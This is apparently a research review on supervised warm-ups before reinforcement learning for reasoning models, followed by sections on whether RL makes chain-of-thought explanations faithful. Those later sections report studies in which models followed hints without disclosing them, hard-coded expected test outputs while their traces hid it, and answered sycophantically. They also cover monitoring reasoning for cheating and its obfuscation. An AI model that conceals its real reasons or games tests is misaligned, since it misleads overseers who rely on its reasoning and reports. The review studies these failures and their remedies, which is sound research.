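In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT on public collections of rationales, followed by GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours. They measured average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. Before RL, Mistral-NeMo-12B scored higher with eight passes over the same rationales than with two, but after RL the eight-pass model scored lower. A caption in the paper describes a milder effect, in which accuracy after RL stops improving beyond two passes.

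With a fixed training budget, two passes over half of the rationales usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Repetition did harm when the model made many passes over the same rationales.

Students trained on the shortest rationales improved faster during SFT than students trained on a random sample, but were much less accurate after RL. Kang and colleagues suggest that short rationales are close to what the student would write anyway, so they are easy to learn but do less to prepare it for hard problems.

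For Qwen3-4B, by contrast, more SFT data raised accuracy substantially before RL, but accuracy after RL was about the same regardless of the amount of data, much as the students in the meme study converged. More passes over the same data lowered Qwen3-4B's final accuracy.

Across the runs with Llama3-8B, accuracy after SFT still explained 43 per cent of the variation in accuracy after RL, so the more accurate student was usually the better choice. However, Kang and colleagues report only the best result from several RL runs and checkpoints for each warm-up. Their results therefore show the accuracy that can follow a warm-up more than the accuracy a developer should expect from a single run.

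### Pass@k and held-out loss

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a student writes $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. Suppose two students each write ten answers to each of two problems:

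| Student | Correct on problem 1 | Correct on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

Student A is more accurate on a single try, but GRPO cannot improve it because all its answers to a given problem earn the same reward. Student B's groups nearly always contain both right and wrong answers, so RL can make the right ones more likely on both problems. B could end up solving both problems, while A still solves only one.

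Kang and colleagues therefore tried to predict accuracy after RL from pass@64, and also from the student's loss on *held-out* rationales, which it hadn't trained on. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy after RL, where 1 means the measure ranked the students in exactly the right order.

| Student | What differed between warm-ups | Accuracy after SFT | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
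| Llama3-8B | Number of examples and passes | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Number of examples and passes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama3-8B | Choice of rationales | 0.69 | 0.94 | not used |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Choice of rationales | 0.70 | 0.98 | not used |

Held-out loss can rise while accuracy improves, so it reveals overtraining that accuracy doesn't show. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a student gives the correct label of three new posts probabilities of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.45. It gets one post right, and its average loss is 0.70. After several more passes through its training data, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.01. The student now gets two posts right, but the 0.01 raises its average loss to 1.57. The mistake on the third post will be hard to correct with RL, because a group of 16 outputs has only a 15 per cent chance of containing the correct label.

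If two students train on different kinds of rationales, one may have a lower held-out loss just because the held-out texts resemble its training data. This is why Kang and colleagues didn't use held-out loss to compare collections of rationales.

Pass@k at large $k$ doesn't always predict how students will rank after RL either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, where they compared students trained on logic puzzles with different versions of the SFT loss.

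Pass@64 would be of little use for moderation, because a student that gives the correct one of two labels only 5 per cent of the time will still produce it at least once in 64 tries on 96 per cent of posts. A developer would learn more by counting the posts on which the student gives both labels in a group of, say, 16 outputs, because those are the posts GRPO can learn from. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they counted the contracts on which all eight outputs were right or all eight were wrong.

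### Training on wrong reasoning

If a student needs only to produce varied answers that are sometimes correct, its warm-up might not need correct reasoning. Misra, Vinod and Dai tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) with OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, on the word problems in GSM8K. They collected 601 wrong solutions from an early RL run and sorted the mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operator or skipping a step. A program then inserted these mistakes into correct solutions and carried each one through the rest of the solution.

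The researchers varied the type and position of the mistake, the share of solutions affected (from 10 to 100 per cent), and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. Including one uncorrupted set for comparison, there were 361 warm-ups. Each student then went through the same RL on the original problems, with a reward based on the correct answers. The main scores are pass@2, which counts a problem as solved if either of two answers is correct.

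| Warm-up | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | no SFT | 35.00 |
| Correct solutions | 43.61 | 60.71 |
| All solutions corrupted, average | 13.80 | about 60 |
| Eight short traces with correct sums | not given here | 60.93 |
| Eight short traces with wrong sums | not given here | 69.30 |

After RL, the model with the worst corrupted warm-up scored only 1.83 points below the one with the correct warm-up. The short traces are three lines long and unrelated to word problems. One gives the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. Training made four passes over eight such traces in batches of four, so the model was updated only eight times, which is unlikely to have taught it much arithmetic.

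Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches *form*, such as where to put the reasoning and the answer, and that RL teaches *function*, the reasoning that solves the problem. Form is especially important here because the scoring program accepts an answer only if it follows a particular marker at the end of the output, so a student that solves the problem but forgets the marker gets no credit. Search agents also seem to need to learn the format before RL. *ACLArena* (2026) reports that RL without warm-up lowered the share of their outputs that were in a valid format.

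It is less clear that RL supplied the reasoning. The student trained with RL alone scored 35.00 with two tries but 80.1 with 32, and none of the warm-ups raised the 32-try score by as much as ten points. The base model must have learned much of the necessary arithmetic before the warm-up or RL. Those stages may mainly have helped it use that knowledge consistently and put the answer in the right place.

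Misra and colleagues also report no correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after RL. This evidence is weakened because the students trained on GSM8K solutions ended RL with such similar accuracy that there was little variation to predict. The gap between students trained on eight correct traces and those trained on eight wrong ones is probably due to chance too. With more than eight traces, students trained on correct sums also did better than every student trained on GSM8K solutions.

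The advantage of short traces could come from brief training. The full warm-up used 6,913 solutions and therefore several thousand updates, while the smallest set used eight updates. Training a student on real solutions for only eight updates would test whether the content or the amount of training made the difference.

The experiment used one small model and one easy dataset, and the uncorrupted solutions came from people, not a teacher model. It suggests that RL can repair a bad warm-up when the model already has most of the skill it needs, but it doesn't show that good rationales are useless for a model without that skill.

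### When the content of the warm-up matters

Llama-3.2-3B lacks that skill. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), it solved only 2.3 per cent of the mathematics test problems, and 2.2 per cent after RL alone. The researchers trained copies of it on rationales from DeepSeek models and then used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips problems for which the outputs are all right or all wrong. The scores are the highest that each student reached.

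| Rationales in the warm-up | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| 102,000, easy problems | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| 102,000, mixed difficulty | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| 102,000, hard problems | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| 889,000 | 67.1 | 70.1 |

The order stayed the same after RL, and the largest collection's lead over the smallest grew from 43.1 to 45.2 points. A thousand rationales should be enough to teach an output format, so format alone can't explain these differences. However, Ding and colleagues limited RL to 200 steps, which added only one to three points. Longer RL might have narrowed the gaps between the students.

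For Qwen2.5-7B, extending a curve fitted to each student's scores gave an estimate of the highest score that longer RL could reach. The estimate was 81.1 points when RL started early in SFT, and 85.7 after 15 times as much SFT on the same 889,000 rationales. Both estimates depend heavily on the fitted curves, because the student's accuracy after SFT peaked at only 76.3.

Ding and colleagues recommend switching to RL when held-out loss has stopped falling and is within 2 per cent of its minimum. With small or easy datasets, they say it can be worth continuing SFT until the loss has risen slightly, but they advise against letting it rise by 10 per cent or more. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites this study as evidence for switching at an early stage of SFT, which is nearly the opposite of what Ding and colleagues recommend.

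This advice is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that repeating rationales can do harm. Both groups found that a student's accuracy can keep rising after its held-out loss reaches its minimum, and that too much training beyond that point hurts the result after RL. A developer who uses accuracy to decide when to stop training will therefore tend to stop too late. Ding and colleagues also found that the collections with the lowest minimum loss led to the best results after RL, with correlations of −0.90 for Qwen and −0.98 for Llama. They compared only a handful of collections, but measured the losses on the same 199 held-out rationales, which partly avoids the problem of comparing losses across different data.

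*Distillation instead of RL.* The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested whether a smaller model could do as well with RL alone as with distillation. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of RL and another on about 800,000 samples generated with the DeepSeek-R1 model. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
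|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL without warm-up | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation without RL | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, including by 25.6 points on AIME, a competition for strong school students. But its teacher had already been through RL on a much larger scale, so the distilled model benefited indirectly from that training. DeepSeek also didn't train the distilled model further with RL, though it expected that doing so could improve the model substantially. The experiment therefore shows that rationales can improve a smaller model more than its own RL does, but not how much of the lead would remain if both copies had RL.

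*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares distillation with zero-RL on the same base model, using only 920 rationales from DeepSeek-R1 for distillation. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), SFT also beat GRPO on five reasoning tests when both methods updated Qwen3-14B the same number of times. The researchers didn't match total computation, and they caution that a different reward or training budget could change the result.

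RL may add little to a student that has already learned from a very strong teacher. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested several models that other groups had made by applying RL to students of DeepSeek-R1. They found little or no statistically significant gain from RL. One model, OpenRS3, had a published score of 46.7 per cent on AIME 2024 but got 29.7 per cent in their test. AIME is so short that changing the random seed can move a model's score by many points, so small differences between warm-ups on AIME mean very little unless researchers average many runs.

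### How imitation narrows a student

SFT raises the probability of whatever word the teacher wrote next, even where the student had several good ways to continue. A little SFT gives the student useful habits, but after a lot of it the student may rarely produce more than one line of reasoning, which leaves RL with fewer alternatives to reward.

Zhang and colleagues found that, of the versions of the SFT loss they tried on Qwen3-1.7B, the one that produced the best accuracy before RL produced the worst afterwards. That version counted only the words to which the student already gave a high probability. Similarly, *PriFT* (2026) reports that a reweighted form of SFT called DFT produced a more accurate student than ordinary SFT, but that student gained less from RL, especially on pass@16. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to DFT concentrating the student's probability on a narrower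 set of solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also point to a mismatch between the teacher's rationales and the student's own writing. During RL, the student may never reach the situations it practised in SFT. Their method, PEAR, gives less weight to a token in the rationale if the student would be unlikely to write what follows it. In one version, the weight on token $t$ is

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

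where $T$ is the length of the rationale, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_\beta$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to each later token, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. Suppose a rationale about the post on the new neighbours contains the word "lock", and the teacher had a probability of 0.72 of continuing as it did. If the student's probability for the same continuation is 0.09 and there is no discount, the weight on "lock" is 0.125, so it counts for an eighth as much as usual.

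In the best case on logic puzzles, PEAR raised accuracy after RL from 13.1 to 38.3 per cent using the same rationales. The method normally needs the teacher's token probabilities, which a commercial teacher may not provide, but Zhang and colleagues also tried substitutes.

A student can also be too weak for RL to help. Without a warm-up, Llama-3.2-3B almost never solved a problem, so nearly all its outputs received a reward of zero. Learning to succeed sometimes is worth some loss of variety for such a model, but the loss may outweigh the benefit if the model already succeeds often.

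Studies of models that read images and text fit this account, according to the survey by Yu and colleagues. One found that SFT could impair later RL, and another found that SFT followed by RL could do worse than RL alone. A third found that SFT helped later RL mainly when the original model was weak, and could hurt when it was strong. This account would also explain why rationales helped so little in the meme experiments, where the original model could already reason. They didn't hurt there, but the warm-up was only a few passes long.

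*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews experiments that support the same conclusion for text models. In these experiments, RL after SFT tended to make existing answers more consistent, while RL applied directly to an early training checkpoint could also raise pass@k at larger $k$. The effect of RL thus depends on what the model can already do and how varied its outputs are.

### Mixing the teacher's rationales into RL

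Instead of finishing SFT before RL begins, a developer can use both at once. The aim is to let the student learn from its own attempts while the teacher helps with problems it can't solve. Several methods do this in different ways:

- LUFFY adds the teacher's rationale to the group of student outputs that GRPO compares.
- ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT, and uses SFT for the problems that the student fails.
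- Prefix-RFT gives the student the beginning of a teacher's solution and lets it write the rest.
- SRFT adds an SFT loss and an RL loss together, with weights that depend on how uncertain the student is.
- HPT uses SFT on a problem if all the student's attempts fail, and GRPO otherwise.

The researchers behind these methods reported better results than with SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that software bugs had weakened many of the baselines. The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into pieces and adds up the changes computed from each one. With one memory-saving setting, DeepSpeed silently dropped the changes from every piece except the first.

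Another bug weighted rationales of different lengths incorrectly. If one group of examples has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, the average loss per token is 0.55. The software would average the two group averages and get 0.75, so each token in the shorter group would count too much.

Fixing both bugs raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0, and the DeepSpeed fix alone accounted for most of the improvement. The mixed methods ran on different software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug weakened only their baselines. Early versions of that software had the weighting bug, which Limozin and colleagues corrected when they reran LUFFY and ReLIFT. SRFT's SFT baseline had a different problem, a learning rate ten times lower than the others. The table compares corrected SFT and RL with the best mixed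 method on each set of tests.

| Student and tests | SFT alone | SFT, then RL | Best mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 52.2 | 57.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science and general knowledge | 52.4 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 33.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 |

SFT followed by RL was clearly more accurate in mathematics, but SRFT still did better on science and general knowledge. The large gap for Llama fits the idea that a weak student needs to learn from rationales before RL can help much. After SFT, Llama earned about 60 per cent of the available reward at the start of RL, while with LUFFY and ReLIFT it started near zero and never passed 30 per cent. Some of the other mixed methods used a simpler prompt for Llama, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

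Comparing students trained with and without the bugs also tests whether a better warm-up leads to a better final model. Limozin and colleagues report that the correctly trained student started RL with a higher reward than the student affected by the bugs, and finished with a higher score. Both students had the same rationales, so here the accuracy gained by fixing the training carried over through RL. DeepSpeed had contained the bug since September 2024, and other studies of rationale distillation that used the affected setting may also have undertrained their students.

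Limozin and colleagues didn't test the mixed methods on a student that had already completed a proper warm-up. When Ding and colleagues did so with Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary RL still gave the best result, and SRFT's score did not stabilize.

### Letting the teacher score the student's own outputs

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) contrasts this with offline distillation, in which the student learns from finished texts by a teacher. A general form of the loss is

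$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\sum_t D\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\ \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

where $y$ is the student's output for input $x$, and $D$ measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token, $\pi_\theta$, are from the teacher's, $\pi_T$.

Suppose the student begins a trace about the neighbours post with "The bigger lock suggests that the writer" and gives "welcomes" and "distrusts" a probability of 0.5 each. If the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95, training makes "distrusts" more probable at that point. GRPO would instead score the trace only after the final label and apply the same score to every word. Ordinary SFT might never have included this case, because the teacher may not have started a sentence that way.

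According to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation. It combines a teacher's detailed guidance with practice on the student's own outputs, so it should suffer less from the mismatch that Zhang and colleagues describe. But the teacher must supply probabilities as well as text.

A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily guide a student better. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a four-billion-parameter teacher trained with RL guided a 1.7-billion-parameter student much worse than a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher did. A useful teacher has to score the student's correct attempts above its wrong ones, and a strong model may give low scores to any text that differs from its own style. The paper also reports that students could raise their scores by changing the length of their outputs without reasoning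 any better.

Ma (2026), in *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, trained copies of one student with different teachers. One teacher was the student's "future self", a copy that had already improved through RL. On 172 competitive programming problems, this teacher raised the student's average score from 7.10 to 13.55 out of 100, while each of two stronger models lowered it below 4. In competition mathematics, the student taught by its future self finished 7 points ahead of one taught by a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. Of the programming teachers, the future self also gave the highest average probability to what the student wrote before training. A developer could measure this probability in advance.

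However, a developer must first run RL to create a future self, so this approach transfers the results of RL but doesn't replace it. Ma also added a reward for working programs to a separate recipe that began with SFT on demonstrations, and found no clear gain over the best distilled student.

A student can be its own teacher without earlier RL if the developer shows one copy the correct solution. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one copy sees only the problem and writes an answer, and a second copy that has seen the solution scores each token of that answer. For the neighbours post, the scoring copy would know that the correct label is "hateful", so it could favour words that make sense only to a reader who knows the label. The same risk arises when a teacher sees the label before writing a rationale.

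## Does reinforcement learning make explanations more or less faithful?

In several experiments, RL that rewarded only correct answers made reasoning traces less faithful, often on tasks that the model could solve without writing out its reasoning. But on some logic puzzles, a short warm-up on a teacher's traces made a student's answers depend more on its reasoning, and this dependence kept growing during RL. The findings disagree partly because researchers use "faithful" for several different properties.

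### What the reward leaves out

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that a reward for the final answer arrives only at the last step of the output. GRPO then gives every word of the trace the same credit. For example, the student that labels the post about the new neighbours as hateful because of "you-know-where" can explain its label in two ways. In one output, it writes that posts with this phrase are usually hateful, which is how it decides. In another, it gives the teacher's account of locks and burglary. Both outputs end in "hateful" and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the faithful explanation.

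RL can still favor faithful explanations indirectly. If a model can't find the answer without working through the steps, outputs that actually work through them will be correct more often, and RL will reinforce those outputs. This effect is weak when the student can classify a post without intermediate steps.

Rewarding how the reasoning looks can make explanations less faithful. In Kmainasi and colleagues' meme experiments, the reward included similarity to a reference explanation, measured by METEOR. Suppose four outputs have the same label, format and length, but two give the model's actual reason for the label and score 0.2 on METEOR, while the other two give a reason the model didn't use and score 0.6. GRPO would give the unfaithful explanations an advantage of 1 and the faithful ones −1.

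Faithfulness matters to anyone who oversees a model by reading its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that reading a coding agent's reasoning could reveal cheating far better than watching its actions and outputs alone. But this works only if the cheating appears in the reasoning. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compared two ways of teaching a model to exploit a flawed reward: training it with RL and automatically rewriting its prompt. The rewritten prompts described the exploit in detail, while the models trained with RL mentioned it less consistently, and usually only in passing.

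### Declines without a teacher's traces

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 questions about counting and spatial relations in pictures. An output earned 0.1 for the right format and 1 if the answer was also correct. A judge model then checked whether the conclusion of each reasoning trace matched the answer. This is a much weaker test than one of full faithfulness, because a trace can match an answer it did not help produce, but a trace that contradicts the answer does not explain it. For example, one released model reasoned that the yellow apples were at the top of the picture and then answered "bottom right".

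As training went on, accuracy rose, but the share of outputs with a correct and matching trace generally fell, even on ordinary questions. The direction of this decline is easier to trust than its size, because Zhao and colleagues plot it without giving a figure for the overall drop and warn that results varied strikingly between random seeds, sometimes more than between training sets.

Their tests of five released models suggest a cause. The researchers started each model's reasoning with a false statement about the picture. The models that still answered correctly most often also had the traces that disagreed most with their answers. These models seem to have got the answer from the picture without correcting the false reasoning, which helps accuracy but would mislead a person reading the trace.

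Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measured whether a model's explanations disclose what influenced its answers, which is closer to what a moderator needs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on mathematics problems that contained no hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. As training went on, the model's explanations less and less often disclosed that it had followed the hints, even though nothing in the training had rewarded hiding them.

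Other experiments in the same paper rewarded a shortcut directly. In one, a small model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Ordinary RL taught the model to follow the guess even when it was wrong, but the model's traces seldom mentioned the guess. In another, a model had to repair faulty code and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It learned to pass nearly all of them, often by hard-coding the expected outputs, while its success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32 per cent. Its traces almost never revealed the hard-coding.

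### Reasoning models that admit more

Chua and Evans (2025) found what looks like the opposite in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*. They compared three reasoning models, trained with RL to solve problems step by step, with ordinary chat models. They added cues to general-knowledge questions and used a judge model to check whether the trace included a statement that the cue had changed the answer. Repeating the cue didn't count. The figures are percentages of the answers that switched.

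| Cue | QwQ-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside one option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The reasoning models admitted a cue's influence more often for nearly every cue, but how often they did so varied widely. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model admitted that this was why it had changed its answer.

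These results don't show that RL made any particular model more faithful, because Chua and Evans compared finished models. Developers usually train chat models with RL too, but with a reward model that scores the whole text, including the reasoning, so the comparison is mainly between two kinds of training.

Chua and Evans suspect that reward models cause unfaithful explanations. To test this, they used GPT-4o in place of a reward model to score pairs of responses in which a model had switched to the cued answer. One response in each pair disclosed the cue's influence and the other concealed it. GPT-4o strongly preferred the responses that concealed it, for every model and cue tested. If a grader has no information that the answer changed, it will rate an admission as a strange reason and a smooth false argument as a good one. The reward models that developers actually used may behave differently,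 but the result suggests that rewarding convincing explanations, as the designer of a moderation system might reasonably want to do, could make them less faithful.

A reward based only on correct answers doesn't penalize a model for saying that it used a hint. Chua and Evans suggest that it might even encourage this, because a model that writes down a piece of evidence can weigh it. This could explain why long training on hard problems produced models like DeepSeek-R1 that mention hints more, while shorter training elsewhere made models mention them less. No experiment here tests this by varying the length and difficulty of training.

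### What happens to distilled students

None of those declines came from applying RL to a student just trained on a teacher's rationales. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found acknowledgments of the professor's influence much more often in the explanations of students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 than in those of ordinary models, but these students had received only supervised training. Two other studies applied RL to students trained on a teacher's traces, and their results differ.

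In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, which had to answer questions about a passage. They called a sentence faithful if the passage supported it, which is closer to a fact-check than to faithfulness. Before RL, the passage supported 67.4 per cent of the student's answers on a set of news questions, but it supported every sentence in only 6 per cent of the traces. During ordinary GRPO, the share of supported answers rose while the share of fully supported traces fell. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the reward, because GRPO reinforces a false step when the trace containing it ends in the right answer.

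The explanation is plausible, but the evidence has two weaknesses. One unsupported sentence is enough to fail a trace, so longer traces fail more often even if each sentence is just as likely to be supported. If each sentence has a 90 per cent chance of being supported, a ten-sentence trace passes 35 per cent of the time and a twenty-sentence trace only 12 per cent. The student's average accuracy over five test sets also fell from 44.9 to 38.7, so the GRPO run may have gone wrong.

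Nie and colleagues also checked whether the unsupported steps were harmless. They took questions that the student had answered correctly after an unsupported step, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about that step. The student gave an unsupported answer to 59 per cent of the new questions. The researchers chose the hardest of five candidate questions each time, which inflates the figure, but many of the unsupported steps evidently reflected a misreading of the passage.

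The closest test of the full two-stage recipe comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They measured how much a model's answer depends on its trace by cutting the trace off after each token and asking for the answer early:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to its final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal. If a student gives "hateful" a probability of 0.95 throughout the trace, the trace made no difference and the score is 0. If the probability is 0.5 for the first half of the trace and 0.99 for the second, the score is about 0.10 with natural logarithms. The measure would therefore be low on two-label moderation tasks even when the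 trace determines the answer, and Yu and colleagues mostly chose tasks with more possible answers.

They also measured *sufficiency*, or whether a reader could get the answer from the trace. They removed the stated answer from the trace and had a second model answer from what remained, once with the question and once without it. The trace counted as sufficient if the two answers matched.

Yu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL alone on 40 kinds of puzzle. Scores for how much the answer depended on the reasoning trace fell for 19 kinds, and scores for the trace's sufficiency fell for 17. On puzzles where both scores ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the traces weren't needed. Both scores rose reliably only where RL raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

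They then picked eight puzzles on which both scores had ended near zero. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote traces for these, with instructions to explain the steps as if to a student. The researchers trained the model on the traces alone, without the answers, and followed this with the same RL. These are approximate scores at the end of RL:

| Teacher traces in the warm-up | Dependence on the trace | Sufficiency |
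|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Both scores fell during RL without a warm-up and rose with one. Accuracy also ended higher with a warm-up, at roughly 0.5 to 0.63 for the larger ones, compared with about 0.3 without. Training on the teacher's traces seems to have given the student a way of working that RL could then reinforce. On one matrix puzzle, the model trained with RL alone wrote vague plans, while the one with a warm-up wrote out each intermediate matrix.

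This is the best evidence that a teacher's reasoning can make a student more faithful after RL, but it covers only part of faithfulness. As with SCOTT, the answer can depend on a trace that leaves out the real cause. The puzzles are also more like arithmetic than most moderation tasks are.

### Rewarding the steps

A reward based only on correct answers ignores the reasoning, and an obvious remedy is to score the reasoning as well. FaithRL, a method from Nie and colleagues, scores each sentence. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. If it is right, a checking model gives each sentence 1 when the passage supports it and −1 when it doesn't. In a trace about the neighbours post, "the writer mentions a bigger lock" would earn 1, while "the writer names the neighbours' country" would earn −1 even though the label was correct.

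The student soon learned to get around this by writing sentences that were true but added nothing, so the researchers added a penalty for repetition. They also cut each trace at its first unsupported sentence and had the student regenerate the rest, which lets GRPO directly compare a bad step with its replacement.

For the distilled student, the share of unsupported sentences in correctly answered cases fell from 21.0 per cent before RL to 7.5 per cent after. The model that checked the sentences was not the one that supplied the rewards, so it is less likely that the student had merely learned to score well with its grader. The resampling seems to matter more than the sentence scores, because without it the share of supported answers averaged 67.2 per cent, hardly better than the 66.2 per cent before any training.

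*FaithRL* (2026) describes a separate method with the same name that also rewards faithful steps. It raised the share of faithful steps by 31.1 per cent on the kind of task used in training but by only 6.5 per cent on other tasks.

Zhao and colleagues tried a simpler reward, which gave credit for a correct answer only if the trace agreed with it. This kept traces consistent with answers, but it also made the model rely more on misleading text. This reliance grew when they combined the reward with training examples that included captions, some true and some false. Copying a true caption gives a correct answer and a matching trace, so it earns the full reward. In one test, a picture showed carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, and the caption said they were celery. The model repeated the caption as its reasoning and answered "celery sticks", so its trace and answer agreed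 but were both wrong. A model trained the same way without the consistency reward answered correctly.

Yu and colleagues had more success when they added their own measures, dependence and sufficiency, to the reward. Rewarding either one generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could make its trace look sufficient by copying the question into it, so they also scored the traces with paraphrases of the question removed, and much of the improvement remained. This approach needs no teacher, but it can't give a model skills it lacks, and accuracy didn't reliably improve on puzzles the model almost never solved.

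### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model's trace if it helped a second model predict the first model's answer to a different version of the same question. One version included a cue, such as the user's own opinion, and the other did not. The second model read the trace from the version with the cue and predicted the answer to the version without it. The trace had to mention the cue's effect if the cue had changed the answer, and avoid attributing the answer to the cue if it hadn't.

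The main score is the *G-mean*, the square root of the product of two shares, which are the share of cue-influenced answers that the reader flags and the share of uninfluenced answers that it leaves unflagged. A reader that flags half of the influenced answers and 2 per cent of the uninfluenced ones scores $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.98} = 0.70$. A reader that never flags an answer scores 0, however rare influenced answers are.

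The researchers compared two ways of training gpt-oss-120b towards this goal. In one, the model sampled eight traces per question and RL reinforced those that made prediction possible. In the other, the model wrote one trace, and if that trace hid the cue, it rewrote the trace to say plainly what had happened and was then trained on the new version. On kinds of cue unseen in training, the model reached a G-mean of 81 per cent with rewriting and about 67 per cent with RL alone. Rewriting was also about five times faster. RL can reinforce an honest trace only if the model happens to write one, but rewriting supplies one when it is missing, much as a supervised warm-up supplies rare labels.

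In one printed example, the user thinks it was acceptable for a woman to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the model agrees. Before training, the model's trace mentions the user's opinion but justifies the answer by calling the offence minor. After training, the model is still sycophantic, but a reader can tell because the trace states that the act would normally count as wrong and that the model is changing its answer to match the user's view.

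The gains were limited, and training barely helped with cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. A larger Qwen model's G-mean rose from 53 to 57 per cent for these cues, but from 34 to 72 per cent for cues in favour of an option. Every question had two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. The model therefore apparently learned to report a particular kind of statement more than whatever had influenced its answer. When the researchers replaced cues with more general changes to the question, such as asking about a different substance, prediction improved by only about two points. Training also lowered accuracy by a point or two because it did not reward correct answers.

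### Making the answer depend on the trace

Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed how RL updates the model. They wanted information from the prompt to reach the answer only through the trace. In their most successful version, *CoT Gradient*, the model writes and earns reward as usual, but only the trace's token positions contribute directly to its parameter updates. For the neighbours post, this would make it harder for RL to strengthen a direct link between "you-know-where" and "hateful", and easier to improve the reasoning between them.

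On the mathematics problems, this version was as accurate as ordinary RL and followed wrong hints about as often. However, the rate at which it admitted using them stayed stable, while it declined under ordinary RL. In code repair, the model hard-coded its answers nearly as often, but the hard-coding appeared in its traces much more often.

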